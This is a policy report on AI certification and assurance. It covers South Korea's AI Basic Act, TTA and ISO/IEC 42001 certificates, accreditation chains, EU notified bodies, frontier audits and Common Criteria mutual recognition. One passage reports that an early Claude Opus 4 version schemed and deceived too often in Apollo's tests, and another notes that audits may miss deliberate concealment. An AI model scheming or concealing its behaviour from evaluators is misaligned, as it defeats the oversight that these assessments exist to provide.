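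A company decides for itself whether its system is high-impact, but it can also ask the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry has 30 days to answer under the draft rules described in The Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'*. If the system is high-impact, the company must manage its risks, protect users, keep people in charge of it and document these measures. It must also explain the system's results and summarise its training data, as far as technically possible.

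Developers of very large models have separate duties. The law firm Cooley (2026) puts the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations) during training. These developers must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the ministry. ITIF objects that computing power is a poor measure of danger, especially as training methods become more efficient. The objection is reasonable, since a developer that trained a dangerous model with slightly less computing power would escape these duties.

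| Article | Who it covers | Force | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30: verification and certification | Any AI company | Voluntary | Only if the company wants one |
| 31: transparency | Providers of generative or high-impact AI | Duty | Not required |
| 32: safety of very large models | Developers above the computing threshold | Duty | Not required; the company reports to the ministry |
| 33 and 34: high-impact AI | Developers, and companies that build on their models | Duty | Not required; the company keeps its own records |
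| 35: impact on basic rights | Providers of high-impact AI | Encouraged | Optional; the company's staff may do the assessment |
| 36: domestic representative | Larger foreign companies with no Korean office | Duty | Not required |

ITIF counts article 35 among the binding rules, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* points out that the article only says companies "shall endeavor" to carry out an impact assessment, which is much weaker than requiring one.

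The domestic representative is a legal contact who files a foreign company's safety reports and deals with the ministry. Under the September 2025 draft rules, a company needs one if it has annual revenue above 1 trillion won (about $690 million), AI revenue above 10 billion won (about $7 million), or an average of more than a million daily Korean users, or if it has received an official order to correct its conduct after a serious safety incident.

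### Public purchasing and enforcement

The Act is most likely to create work for assessors through public purchasing. When public bodies buy high-impact AI, they must give priority to products that have undergone an impact assessment. The Seoul law firm Shin & Kim says certified products will also get preference.

A newer rule weakens that incentive. Since 21 July 2026, public bodies have had to give priority to AI products in general. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a note on the draft decree, explains that a product qualifies if the national AI industry association confirms that it uses AI. The association does not have to confirm that it is safe or fair. Outside the high-impact areas, a maker could get this preference without any assessment of trustworthiness. Companies were still questioning the criteria that define those areas in July, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법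 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), a Korean newspaper report.

The Ministry of Science and ICT promised not to fine anyone under the Act for at least a year, so the earliest fines could come in late January 2027. During this period, it will investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations, according to the news site DigitalToday. The largest fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), which is 7% of the lowest cost estimate for an AAL-1 audit.

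At least one large foreign company likes this approach. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례* (심, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, called the Act a useful reference for regulators elsewhere. The ministry is also relying on persuasion in its ethics principles, published in August. *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government plans to follow them with self-assessment checklists for companies. The checklists may improve companies' habits, but they won't bring assessors much business.

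### The TTA certificate

The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a Korean standards and testing body, was certifying AI before the Act existed. It runs its scheme, CAT, with the ministry. Assessors examine how a developer governs its AI, how transparent it is and who is accountable when something goes wrong.

TTA also publishes a guidebook for developers that lists 67 items to verify and probably shares much of its content with the certification criteria. NIST (2024) has a document that matches these items to the 72 subcategories of its guidance on AI risk, similar to its documents for Singapore's AI Verify.

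CAT covers organisations as well as products. DigitalToday reports that TTA certified the government of Gyeonggi Province after reviewing its decision-making, use of data, organisational culture, compliance and risk management. The review followed ISO/IEC 38507, a standard on how organisations govern AI. Someone who sees the mark therefore needs to check whether it covers a product or an organisation.

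It is unclear what TTA charges or how many certificates it has issued. Those numbers would make it easier to tell whether CAT is a real market or closer to a public service for Korean companies.

### One certified model

FortyTwoMaru, a Korean start-up, makes a small language model called LLM42. TTA assessed it against 11 requirements, and in November 2024 the company announced that it was the first in Korea to win the certificate for a generative language model, according to The Asia Business Daily's *FortytwoMaru, First in Korea to Obtain AI Reliability Certification*.

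If a bank in Busan wanted to use LLM42 to help assess loan applications, the certificate would be some evidence that FortyTwoMaru develops its model responsibly. It would not show whether the finished system treats applicants fairly, because the bank would add its own data, instructions and rules.

The bank would have its own legal duties, because lending is a high-impact use. It would need a risk plan, a way to explain decisions and staff to supervise the system, whether or not the model had a certificate. The rules for very large models would almost certainly not apply. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 10 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data would therefore need about 6 × 10²³ operations, or 0.6% of the threshold for those rules.

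The bank would learn more from a test of the finished system. Selectstar, a private Korean evaluator, runs such tests. *“대출 된다”는 AI 오답 잡는다…셀렉트스타의 'AI 안전검사' 현장* (정, 2026), a newspaper report, describes how the company designs tests for a client's own service and attacks that service to find weaknesses, such as a chatbot wrongly telling a customer that a loan is available. Selectstar's work resembles that of Singapore's accredited testers.

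### Foreign models and the Korean institute

No foreign frontier developer appears to have sought a TTA certificate or given a Korean evaluator access to a model before release. The Act requires neither, and a developer has little reason to seek a certificate that its Korean customers have not asked for.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which has its legal basis in article 12, tests recent Korean and foreign models for risks in cybersecurity, national security and the behaviour of autonomous agents, according to 정. This is useful experience, but the institute could test released models with much the same access as any paying customer. It would need a developer's help to switch off safeguards or look inside a closed model, as Britain's institute has found.

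Anyone who leaks company secrets learned through work under the Act faces up to three years in prison. That might make a developer more willing to show documents to Korean officials, but it would not remove the risk of theft or settle what the American government allows. Stan reports that the White House asked in September to review models before Britain did because "they're American companies", a reason that would also apply to a Korean request.

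ITIF suggests a more practical role for the institute, which is to test AI in hospitals, banks and schools after release, record failures and publish the results. It could often do this with permission from the Korean organisation using the system, without waiting for a developer in California. Tests in Korean, on Korean customers' problems, might also find faults that American evaluators had missed. But these tests would come too late to influence a model's release, and the institute would still lose access if the US government cut off foreign users again.

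### Whether the Korean market gives leverage

The argument for leverage is that foreign developers want Korean customers, so South Korea can demand outside checks in return for access to its market. It has already restricted one foreign AI company. In February 2025, its privacy regulator suspended new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over possible breaches of privacy law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

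The AI Basic Act gives the science ministry less power than that episode might suggest. The ministry can demand documents, inspect offices and order a company to stop breaking the rules, but the fine for ignoring its order is still at most 30 million won. That is 0.3% of annual AI revenue for a foreign company with 10 billion won in AI sales. If the ministry demanded an AAL-1 audit, a company that cared only about money would pay the fine. A large developer might comply anyway, but more to protect its reputation from a public fight with the government than to avoid the fine.

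Even a larger fine would have limits, because South Korea is a market of only about 52 million people and a developer facing an expensive demand could delay its launch there while selling elsewhere. The delay would hurt Korean companies that build products on the developer's model, and they would probably complain to their government. The threat of a fine is most credible when meeting the demand would cost the developer little compared with its Korean sales.

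Korean customers also have indirect leverage over foreign developers. A Korean bank that uses a foreign model for loans must summarise the system's training data, which gives it a reason to ask the developer for information. If many banks and hospitals asked the same questions, the developer might find it cheaper to pay for one independent report than to answer each of them. For now, though, the duty applies only as far as is technically possible, so a developer can reveal very little and the bank can still say that it did its best.

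American resistance makes it harder for South Korea to take a tougher approach. The International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, has called the Act a "potential regulatory challenge" for American companies. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objected that the draft rules did not clearly separate the duties of developers from those of companies that use their models. It also had serious concerns about the scope of high-impact AI and about the impact assessments (CCIA, 2025). ITIF wants the National Assembly to remove the revenue and user thresholds for domestic representatives because they apply only to foreign firms.

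These are complaints and lobbying, not sanctions, and they do not prove that Washington forced South Korea to soften the Act. The science minister was already promising minimal regulation in April 2025, and the government has its own reasons to limit the burden on an AI industry it wants to promote. But the Act already attracts complaints for requiring reports and a local contact, so a compulsory audit by Korean assessors would surely attract more.

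### Who benefits from the certificates

Most known holders of South Korea's various AI certificates are household names there. Samsung has a joint certificate from the Korean Standards Association and the Norwegian certifier Nemko. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai AutoEver Awarded Korea's First Industrial AI Certification* reports that Hyundai AutoEver, the carmaker's software company, obtained a certificate from the Korea Testing Laboratory for a system that finds surface defects. The forum behind that scheme aims to make Korean AI exports more competitive, and CAT has a similar purpose.

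Helping domestic companies is a legitimate aim, and these schemes give Korean assessors practice. But the ministry promotes the AI industry, enforces the Act and helps to run CAT, so it has the same conflict of interest as Singapore's IMDA. A foreign buyer could reasonably wonder how often TTA rejects applications from Korean companies.

South Korea relies on foreign organizations when it wants an assessment to be credible abroad. 이 (2026) reports in *NIPA, 글로벌 AI 평가기관과 국내 AI 모델 경쟁력 검증한다* that the country's IT promotion agency, NIPA, signed an agreement in September 2026 with the independent tester Artificial Analysis to test Korean models' performance. A month earlier, according to 박 (2026) in *TTA, EU CE인증 공인시험소 지정…국내서 CRA 대응 지원*, Nemko had named TTA as a test laboratory for European product approval. Korean exporters can now have their products tested at home for the EU's Cyber Resilience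 Act, but they still depend on a European certifier's name for credibility.

Public purchasing could bring foreign developers into the Korean system without a new legal duty. If hospitals and ministries gave real weight to certificates when buying high-impact AI, a Californian company that wanted those contracts would have a reason to apply to TTA. The same rule would apply to its Korean competitors, so the US government would find it harder to call the policy discriminatory. TTA would probably get enough information to judge the product being sold, but not enough to audit the company that trained the model.

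## Whether an AI certificate is accepted abroad

Korean exporters rely on Nemko's name because European buyers already know it. A certificate for an AI management system should depend less on the certifier's name, because the standard behind it, ISO/IEC 42001, is the same everywhere and accreditation bodies in many countries have agreed to accept each other's work. Foreign customers who ask for such a certificate will usually accept it, but EU regulators do not have to, because the AI Act has its own rules about who may assess high-risk systems.

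### From Leeds to Toronto

The Leeds company that hopes to sell its recruitment tool to a bank in Toronto must first organise its AI work as ISO/IEC 42001 requires. According to CEPA's summary, it must assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. ISO and IEC, two standards organisations in Geneva, published the standard in December 2023, but they leave inspecting companies and issuing certificates to private certifiers.

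Anyone can issue a certificate, so someone has to check the certifiers. UKAS does this using two standards, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers the competence, impartiality and consistency of firms that certify management systems of any kind. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certifying AI management systems.

To avoid conflicts of interest, one of those additions bars certifiers from selling their ISO/IEC 42001 clients consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. The rule appears in NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), a form from India's accreditor of certification bodies. BSI therefore could not advise the Leeds company on how to pass and then certify it. The published criteria for Singapore's AI TAP contain no such rule.

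UKAS also watches certifiers at work with their clients, and in September 2025 it was doing so in Britain, the United States, China and India. If the company and its certifier were in Singapore, the Singapore Accreditation Council would do the checking. Its programme uses the same two standards. The council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* shows that the programme began with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, before that standard was published.

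The last link connects UKAS to its foreign counterparts. Accreditation bodies examine each other against another standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and those that pass can join an arrangement to recognise each other's accreditations. Until the end of 2025, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran one such arrangement, mainly for certifiers, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the other, mainly for laboratories and inspectors.

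On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which has its legal seat in New Zealand, replaced them both. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026) says that existing accreditations remain valid and that six regional groups will continue to support the peer evaluations. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *SAC Maintains Full Recognition Following Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch* confirms that Singapore has kept its full recognition.

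The Toronto bank can now trust a certifier it has never dealt with. Canada's accreditor, the Standards Council of Canada, was a member of the IAF arrangement, so it treats UKAS's work within the agreed fields as equal to its own. Nobody in Canada has to inspect BSI or the Leeds company again. UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* repeats the slogan for this, "accredited once, accepted everywhere".

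BSI's behaviour suggests that the slogan is too optimistic. It already had Dutch accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 when it obtained accreditation from UKAS in November 2025 (BSI, 2025). Four months later it added a third, from the American accreditor ANAB (BSI, 2026). If all customers treated the three as equal, BSI would have little reason to pay for more than one. Some customers probably prefer a mark they recognise, and BSI can also advertise that it was the first to hold all three.

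The arrangement commits accreditors to accept each other's work, but it does not bind the bank, which could insist on an American mark or ignore the certificate. Regulators are equally free unless they write the arrangement into their rules, as IAF encourages them to do. An accreditor is also recognized only for agreed kinds of work, so a careful buyer would check that these include AI management systems.

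### Who holds a certificate

At least three certifiers have ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation from UKAS, Britain's accreditor. BSI was the first, LRQA has announced its own, and Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported ISOQAR's in March. All three were among the seven firms in UKAS's first group of applicants, and the second group had 12 more organisations. If every applicant passed, UKAS would have 19 accredited certifiers, including at least one American firm, Schellman, from the first group.

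Certificates are harder to count, because GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives worldwide totals for 16 standards but not for ISO/IEC 42001. The totals for older standards give some idea of how large the market could become. Organisations held 96,709 certificates for information security under ISO/IEC 27001 and about 1.47 million for quality management under ISO 9001. The total for ISO/IEC 42001 is probably far smaller, since that standard was only a year old at the end of 2024.

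Many of the best-known AI companies already have a certificate. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025 from Schellman, which issued it under ANAB's accreditation (Anthropic, 2025). OpenAI's *Security & privacy* says the company's AI management system covers its consumer and business products and models. The page lists the certificate under "Our accreditations", although the accreditation belongs to the certifier.

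Google's certificate covers its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app, according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*. Microsoft announced certification for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. AWS had four services certified in November 2024 and passed a follow-up audit a year later with no findings. Cohere (2025), a Canadian developer, reported its certification in June 2025.

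Britain was slow to enter this market. UKAS accredited its first AI certifier ten months after Anthropic had obtained a certificate from an American firm with an American accreditor. British certifiers could still win customers, because certificates need renewal and companies can change certifiers. BSI's American accreditation may help it compete.

Certifiers in smaller countries can work for frontier developers and avoid most of the access problems that frontier auditors face, because they do not need the model's weights or a version without safeguards. EY CertifyPoint, an Amsterdam-based certifier owned by the accounting group EY, has certified Google Cloud's quality management since 2021. AI certificates use a different standard, but the work is similar and Google Cloud is part of a frontier developer.

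### What the certificate shows

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's procedures, not the safety of its models. Google Cloud says the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". The company decides which controls suit its risks, and the certifier checks that it decided in an orderly way and does what its documents say.

Anthropic obtained its certificate in 2025, the same year that Apollo advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too often. The two findings are compatible, because a certifier might ask whether Anthropic had a procedure for testing models and acting on bad results, and the company's response to Apollo could even count in its favour. But the certifier would not have run Apollo's tests, and a customer who had seen only the certificate would not have known about the scheming.

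Certifiers also look at only a sample of what a company does. EY CertifyPoint's *Spring 2026 Cloud QMS Master Certificate* (2026), issued to Google, states that it therefore gives no assurance about the organisation's performance. It also does not allow the company to use the certificate to label products or services. This certificate covers quality management, but assessors of AI management work from samples too.

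A buyer should also check what a certificate covers. Microsoft's certificate for Security Copilot is no evidence about Microsoft products outside the certified list. It could also remain valid if Microsoft replaced the underlying model, because it covers the process for making such changes.

CEPA calls ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark", which fairly describes how corporate buyers use it. A purchasing department may have hundreds of suppliers and no way to test their models, so a certificate helps it exclude suppliers that have no system for managing AI. However, a certificate is a poor reason to let a supplier's model control critical infrastructure such as a power station.

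### When EU law requires an outside assessor

European customers can ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate too, but it does not create a legal presumption that a high-risk system complies with the AI Act. European standards are meant to create that presumption. CEPA reports that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published the first one in July 2026, on how developers of high-risk AI organise and document quality controls. Once the European Commission formally recognises it, companies that follow it will gain the presumption for the requirements it covers. The two standards overlap in subject, but neither can replace the other.

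The EU AI Act does not require an outside assessor for most of the high-risk uses it lists. Where it does, the assessor must be a notified body, which an EU government has designated for the work. Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues at Germany's accreditation body traced which systems need a notified body in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026).

The Act lists eight areas in which a stand-alone AI system can be high-risk, including education, employment and law enforcement. In seven of them, developers assess their own systems. The Leeds company's recruitment tool would be high-risk in the EU because it falls under employment, so the company would complete an internal assessment and take responsibility for the result. It would not need to hire BSI, and doing so would not satisfy the law.

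Biometrics, which includes some face-recognition systems, is the exception. A developer needs a notified body if suitable European standards are unavailable or if it has not fully applied them. Otherwise, it can choose to assess itself. The market for notified bodies could therefore shrink as standards bodies finish their work, unless developers choose to pay for an outside assessment.

AI inside regulated products follows a different route. A medical device, for example, may already need an outside assessment under medical law. If it does, and the AI is a safety component of the device or the device itself, the AI is high-risk and the same assessor also checks it against the AI Act. If the product's own law requires no outside assessment, the AI does not become high-risk by this route.

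Jacobs and colleagues object that whether a product needs a notified body depends on how dangerous lawmakers considered it without AI. A harmless product might become dangerous when software starts making its decisions, and still not need a notified body. Their objection is sound, though they acknowledge that some product laws reduce the problem. For example, the EU's machinery regulation requires an outside assessor when a machine uses self-evolving machine learning for a safety function.

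The 2026 amendments further reduced assessment work under the AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarifies that AI used only for convenience, efficiency or helping the user is not a safety component. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the same law moved machinery to a list of products governed by their own sector's rules. Machinery assessors may keep much of their business, but mainly under the machinery regulation.

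The amendments also postponed the rules. Obligations for the eight listed areas now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. That is 16 months later than planned. Obligations for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas. In the text of the amendments, the European Union attributes the delay partly to late standards and slow progress in setting up national assessment systems.

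Firms that prepared early must now wait for customers. DEKRA, a German testing company, still expected the obligations to begin in August 2026 when the Dutch Accreditation Council accredited it to assess biometric AI. Before an accredited firm can act as a notified body, a government must also designate it and notify the Commission.

European accreditors recommend that firms assessing biometric systems be accredited under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for firms that certify products, because the assessor must examine the system's technical documentation as well as the company's procedures. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which is enough to certify management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, does not show that a firm can do both.

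### How assessors outside the EU can take part

*Article 39* of the EU's AI Act allows an assessor from outside the EU to do a notified body's work if the EU has an agreement with the assessor's country. The assessor must also meet the requirements for notified bodies or provide an equivalent level of compliance. *Recital 127*, in the Act's preamble, says the European Commission should pursue such agreements, but it gives no deadline and names no countries.

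Britain, Switzerland, Norway, Canada and Singapore have agreements with the EU that deal with product assessment to some degree. Britain's covers less than those of Switzerland and Norway, the other two countries close to the EU market. None of the five appears to have an agreement in force that covers assessments under the AI Act.

| Country | Relevant agreement with the EU | Position on the AI Act | Most practical route |
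|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement | Adoption into the agreement under review in June 2026 | Wait for adoption, then qualify as a notified body |
| Switzerland | Mutual recognition agreement signed in 1999 | Covers named product sectors, with no chapter for AI | Negotiate an AI chapter or open an EU office |
| Canada | Protocol to the 2016 trade agreement, CETA | Covers named types of goods; AI is not one | Extend the list or open an EU office |
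| Britain | 2020 Trade and Cooperation Agreement | No general recognition of British assessors | Open an EU office |
| Singapore | Free trade agreement in force since 2019 | Limited provisions on electronics; no notified-body role | Open an EU office or work for a notified body |

Norway has the best prospects. The EEA Agreement brings it into the EU's single market, and the AI Act's drafters marked the law as relevant to the EEA. In June 2026 the Act's adoption into the agreement was still under scrutiny, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the law. After adoption, Norwegian assessors could become notified bodies on much the same terms as German or Dutch ones, without using Article 39. In return, Norway would accept EU rules that it has no vote on.

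Switzerland's agreement with the EU has long let Swiss assessors check many products for the EU market. When wider negotiations failed in 2021, the EU did not update the agreement's chapter on medical devices. Swiss assessors then lost their recognition under the new EU rules for those products, although their competence had not changed. A country that built an industry on Article 39 would run the same risk.

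Canada's protocol is the closest in method to the voluntary system. Each side can recognise assessors that the other side's accreditor has approved, so the EU does not have to inspect every Canadian firm. Extending this method to AI would be simpler than inventing a new one, but both sides would have to agree, and Canada has no general AI law for the EU to recognise in exchange.

Moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct procedures could help Switzerland and Canada, because their agreements with the EU already cover machinery. If the parties updated those agreements for the new machinery regulation, Swiss and Canadian assessors might be able to check some AI safety functions without a separate agreement on AI. This market would be small and mostly for firms with machinery expertise.

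Britain lost its notified bodies when it left the single market at the end of 2020, but its largest certifier has found a way round this. BSI (2026) announced in March that it had temporary Dutch accreditation to assess biometric AI under the Act. It already had the staff and legal structure to expand because its Dutch company serves as a notified body for medical devices. A small British testing firm would struggle to do the same. The Netherlands would also gain some of the jobs and supervise the work, though the profits would go to a British parent.

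Singapore is furthest from legal acceptance. Its accreditor's membership in the worldwide arrangement helps with voluntary certificates but does not satisfy Article 39, which requires an agreement with the EU itself. Resaro's German office might help it more in the EU market than its AI TAP accreditation does. Singaporean testers could also work for an existing notified body, much as TTA in South Korea tests products for Nemko. The notified body would then sign the result and control the client relationship.

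For the next few years, a British or Singaporean government would probably gain more from encouraging foreign buyers to accept ISO/IEC 42001 certificates than from seeking an agreement with the EU under Article 39. The voluntary arrangement already exists and covers customers worldwide. An EU agreement would take years to negotiate and might open only a modest market for biometric checks. It would become much more valuable if the EU later required outside assessment of recruitment, lending or education systems, so it may still be worth requesting in wider trade talks.

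### What a frontier audit lacks

Neither route would get an audit of a frontier model accepted abroad. The EU regulates the largest general-purpose models under separate rules and a code of practice, so notified bodies do not approve them. The voluntary arrangement cannot cover these audits until accreditors have an agreed standard for judging them.

Some of the necessary standards exist. An accreditor could probably use ISO/IEC 17020, the general standard for inspection bodies, to check that a frontier auditor was impartial, kept proper records and had staff able to make professional judgements. But the accreditor would also need a definition of a frontier audit, and no agreed international standard sets out what a frontier developer must do, what evidence an auditor must see and how certain the auditor must be before signing.

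The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and his co-authors come closest to such a standard, but no standards body has adopted them. Researchers still define black-box and grey-box access differently, so a regulator in Ottawa could not assume that auditors in Seoul and London had done the same work for their AAL-1 reports. Singapore's proposed testing standard would help with red teaming and benchmarks, but it would not cover how to check a developer's computing records or verify that its managers follow their own release rules.

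AAL-1 is the sensible place to begin because it is based on work that evaluators already do. Britain, Singapore, South Korea and Canada could agree on the minimum contents of an AAL-1 report and ask their accreditors to try assessing auditors against it. They would need at least one frontier developer to take part, since the auditors would otherwise have nothing to practise on.

A middle power would not have to wait for a complete set of rules. Anthropic obtained its accredited certificate before ISO and IEC had published the standard for AI certifiers, and accreditors tightened their requirements afterwards. Starting early with frontier audits would be riskier, because a weak audit could lead a government to trust a dangerous model, which is more serious than the embarrassment a weak management certificate might cause a purchasing department. Auditors would therefore need to state plainly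 in early reports that they had not tested for deliberate concealment.

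## What Common Criteria shows about mutual recognition

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard for judging the security of IT products such as passport chips, firewalls and office printers. Governments have accepted each other's evaluations under it for more than 25 years, and it is the closest precedent for countries accepting each other's technical findings about AI. A smaller country can become a major issuer of certificates under such a system. The Netherlands issues about as many as the United States, though Singapore, which also has the right to issue them, issued none in 2024.

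### How a product gets its certificate

Suppose a company wants to sell a chip for passports. As the sponsor, it chooses a laboratory and pays for the evaluation. It defines the target of evaluation (the exact product and version the laboratory will examine) and lists the threats the chip should withstand. Most sponsors work from a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product. *CC Statistics 2024*, an annual count by the Spanish testing laboratory jtsec, reports that 85% of certified products used one in 2024.

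The laboratory studies the design and tests the chip. A certification body, traditionally part of a national government, then reviews this work and issues the certificate. Like the AI Assurance Levels, the evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, grade how thorough the checking was, not the product itself. At EAL2, the laboratory works from a fairly general description of the design. At EAL4 it also reads source code, and EAL7 requires a mathematical model of the design. A firewall could reach EAL4 even if the evaluation covered only a very short list of protections.

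To license a laboratory, TrustCB, a Dutch certification body, requires accreditation, trained evaluators who have passed an exam, and secure handling of clients' samples and documents. A new laboratory must then complete a trial evaluation on a real product. TrustCB audits every laboratory each year and can withdraw its licence. Singapore's accreditation of AI testers requires a track record, but its published criteria do not include a supervised trial.

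### Who issues and who accepts

The official Common Criteria website lists 36 member countries. Half of them issue certificates, and the rest only accept them. Accepting is cheaper, since Ethiopia or Ukraine can use the results of German laboratories without building their own.

A country that wants to issue certificates must first let experts from existing issuers watch it certify a product. A committee of members then votes, as it did when it admitted India in August 2013. The experts repeat their checks from time to time, so members don't have to take each other's competence on trust.

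Some buyers do rely on mutual recognition. *SoK* (2026), a paper by an experienced evaluator on how evaluations fail, reports that products for US national security systems need certification against American protection profiles. atsec, which runs laboratories in several countries, reports in *One Year of EUCC* (2026) that it completed about 240 evaluations under the Swedish, German and Italian schemes. The American list of approved products includes 52 of them, 33 of which came through Sweden. A Swedish certificate can therefore help a product get into American national security systems, provided the laboratory tested it against American requirements.

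### Why recognition stops at EAL2

The original arrangement covered levels up to EAL4. In September 2014, 26 governments agreed to recognise only EAL1 and EAL2 for most products. They still recognise certificates up to EAL4 for products evaluated against a collaborative protection profile, which companies, laboratories and governments from several countries write together.

According to the official announcement, reproduced in the Common Criteria portal's *News and Events*, the governments wanted results that were comparable, reproducible and cost-effective. Countries had been setting different requirements for similar products, so a company might have to certify the same firewall several times. The governments also wanted to make certified products more secure without raising costs or delaying sales. About 10 countries and 10 to 20 companies joined each of the first groups that wrote requirements.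 Manufacturers know the technology best, but they have an interest in requirements their products already meet.

The Common Criteria portal's *Certified Products* explains that members treat a certificate above the recognition limit as equivalent to a lower, recognised level. A company that paid for EAL5 certification may therefore have it recognised only at a much lower level in Canada or Japan.

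European countries went further among themselves. Under their 2010 agreement, SOG-IS, they recognised ordinary products up to EAL4, and to higher levels in a few technical domains, chiefly smart cards and tamper-resistant hardware. Laboratories in those fields had agreed on how to rate the difficulty of an attack, so one country could interpret another's results.

The EU has since replaced its members' national schemes with a common one, EUCC, which has two levels, "substantial" and "high". *EUCC Certification Scheme*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, says EUCC builds on the SOG-IS framework that 17 member states already used. The old schemes stopped issuing new certificates around the start of March 2026. *EU Common Criteria (EUCC) Certification Scheme*, from the smart-card industry's trade association, Eurosmart, called international recognition "a significant uncertainty" and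 asked governments to keep the worldwide arrangement going. In the Netherlands, a company can now ask for its EUCC certificate to also count under the worldwide arrangement, according to TrustCB.

### The Dutch speciality

The Netherlands issued 31 certificates in 2019, as jtsec's *CC Statistics for 2019* reports, and 105 in 2023, more than any other country. jtsec gives these figures for the largest issuers and some smaller ones:

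| Country | Certificates in 2023 | Certificates in 2024 | Share of all certificates, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 87 | 74 | 19% |
| United States | 87 | 73 | 15% |
| Netherlands | 105 | 69 | 18% |
| Germany | 49 | 43 | 13% |
| Canada | 27 | 33 | 7% |
| Japan | 34 | 17 | 9% |
| South Korea | 10 | 15 | 2% |
| Sweden | 19 | 11 | 5% |
| Norway | 1 | 3 | Under 1% |
| Singapore | 8 | 0 | 1% |

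The Dutch specialise in difficult evaluations. In 2024, 62 of their 69 certificates were at EAL4 or higher, including the only EAL7 certificate in the world that year. All 73 American certificates were for products tested against a protection profile, with no EAL. The leading Dutch laboratory, SGS Brightsight in Delft, has had a licence to evaluate smart cards up to EAL7 but ordinary IT products only up to EAL4, according to TrustCB. Brightsight and its foreign branches evaluated 372 products between 2020 and 2024, about twice as many as any other laboratory.

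Evaluating smart cards suits a specialist laboratory because an attacker may have the card in hand. Evaluators have to try what a well-equipped thief would try, such as firing a laser at the chip or measuring its power use to work out a secret key. The equipment is expensive and the skill takes years to learn, so it is hard for new laboratories to catch up with established ones. There is also plenty of work, since chips and smart cards account for 32.8% of all certificates, according to *Common Criteria*, an online database run by the sec-certs research project.

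The Netherlands also had a large domestic customer, the Eindhoven chipmaker NXP, which had 37 products certified in 2024, more than any other manufacturer. A middle power without a frontier developer has no equivalent domestic customer for AI audits.

Foreign companies use the Dutch system too. TrustCB's *EUCC Certificates* lists six certificates issued between August 2025 and January 2026, four of them for NXP, one for the American company Cisco and one for China's Huawei. Brightsight evaluated both the Cisco and the Huawei products, although the American and Chinese governments distrust each other's technology. This is encouraging for any middle power that hopes to be a neutral assessor. But both evaluations were at EAL2, which does not require the manufacturer to hand over its source code, let alone anything as valuable as a frontier model's weights.

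The Dutch don't keep all the benefits. Brightsight belongs to SGS, a Swiss group, and Riscure, another specialist laboratory in Delft, belongs to the American company Keysight. The jobs and skills are in Delft, but the profits go abroad, and the owners could move work elsewhere. Brightsight already has laboratories in Spain, France and Austria. The business can also shrink quickly. The number of Dutch certificates fell by 36 in 2024, and Brightsight's total fell by 37 products, though a single year's fall may be mostly a matter of timing.

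### Countries that gained less

Singapore left the arrangement in June 2015 because it could not find enough staff and money for the programme. It rejoined a year later as a country that accepted certificates but did not issue them. It won the right to issue them in January 2019, about two and a half years after rejoining, which is quick for a small state.

The business has been slower to arrive. jtsec found eight Singaporean certificates in 2023 and none in 2024, though it can count only those that certification bodies publish. Much of the expertise is also foreign. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *SCCS and NITES Approved Laboratories* lists laboratories in Munich, Bonn and Delft. Qatar is a more extreme case. It became an issuer in 2023 and issued one certificate the next year, but all four laboratories listed for it in the Common Criteria portal's *Licensed Laboratories* are in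 Italy, Turkey or Germany.

South Korea has six licensed laboratories, including TTA, which also certifies AI. But the country issued only 15 certificates in 2024, while Samsung alone had 27 products certified, so Samsung must have had at least 12 of them certified in other countries. Dutch laboratories benefited because NXP, a Dutch manufacturer, used them, but the arrangement doesn't require companies to certify their products at home, and mutual recognition makes it easier to do so abroad.

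Britain stopped issuing certificates in October 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre said that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security, and that British buyers and developers had little demand for certification. Britain still accepts other members' certificates and helps to write protection profiles. New Zealand made the same move in 2021, after years of running a joint scheme with Australia.

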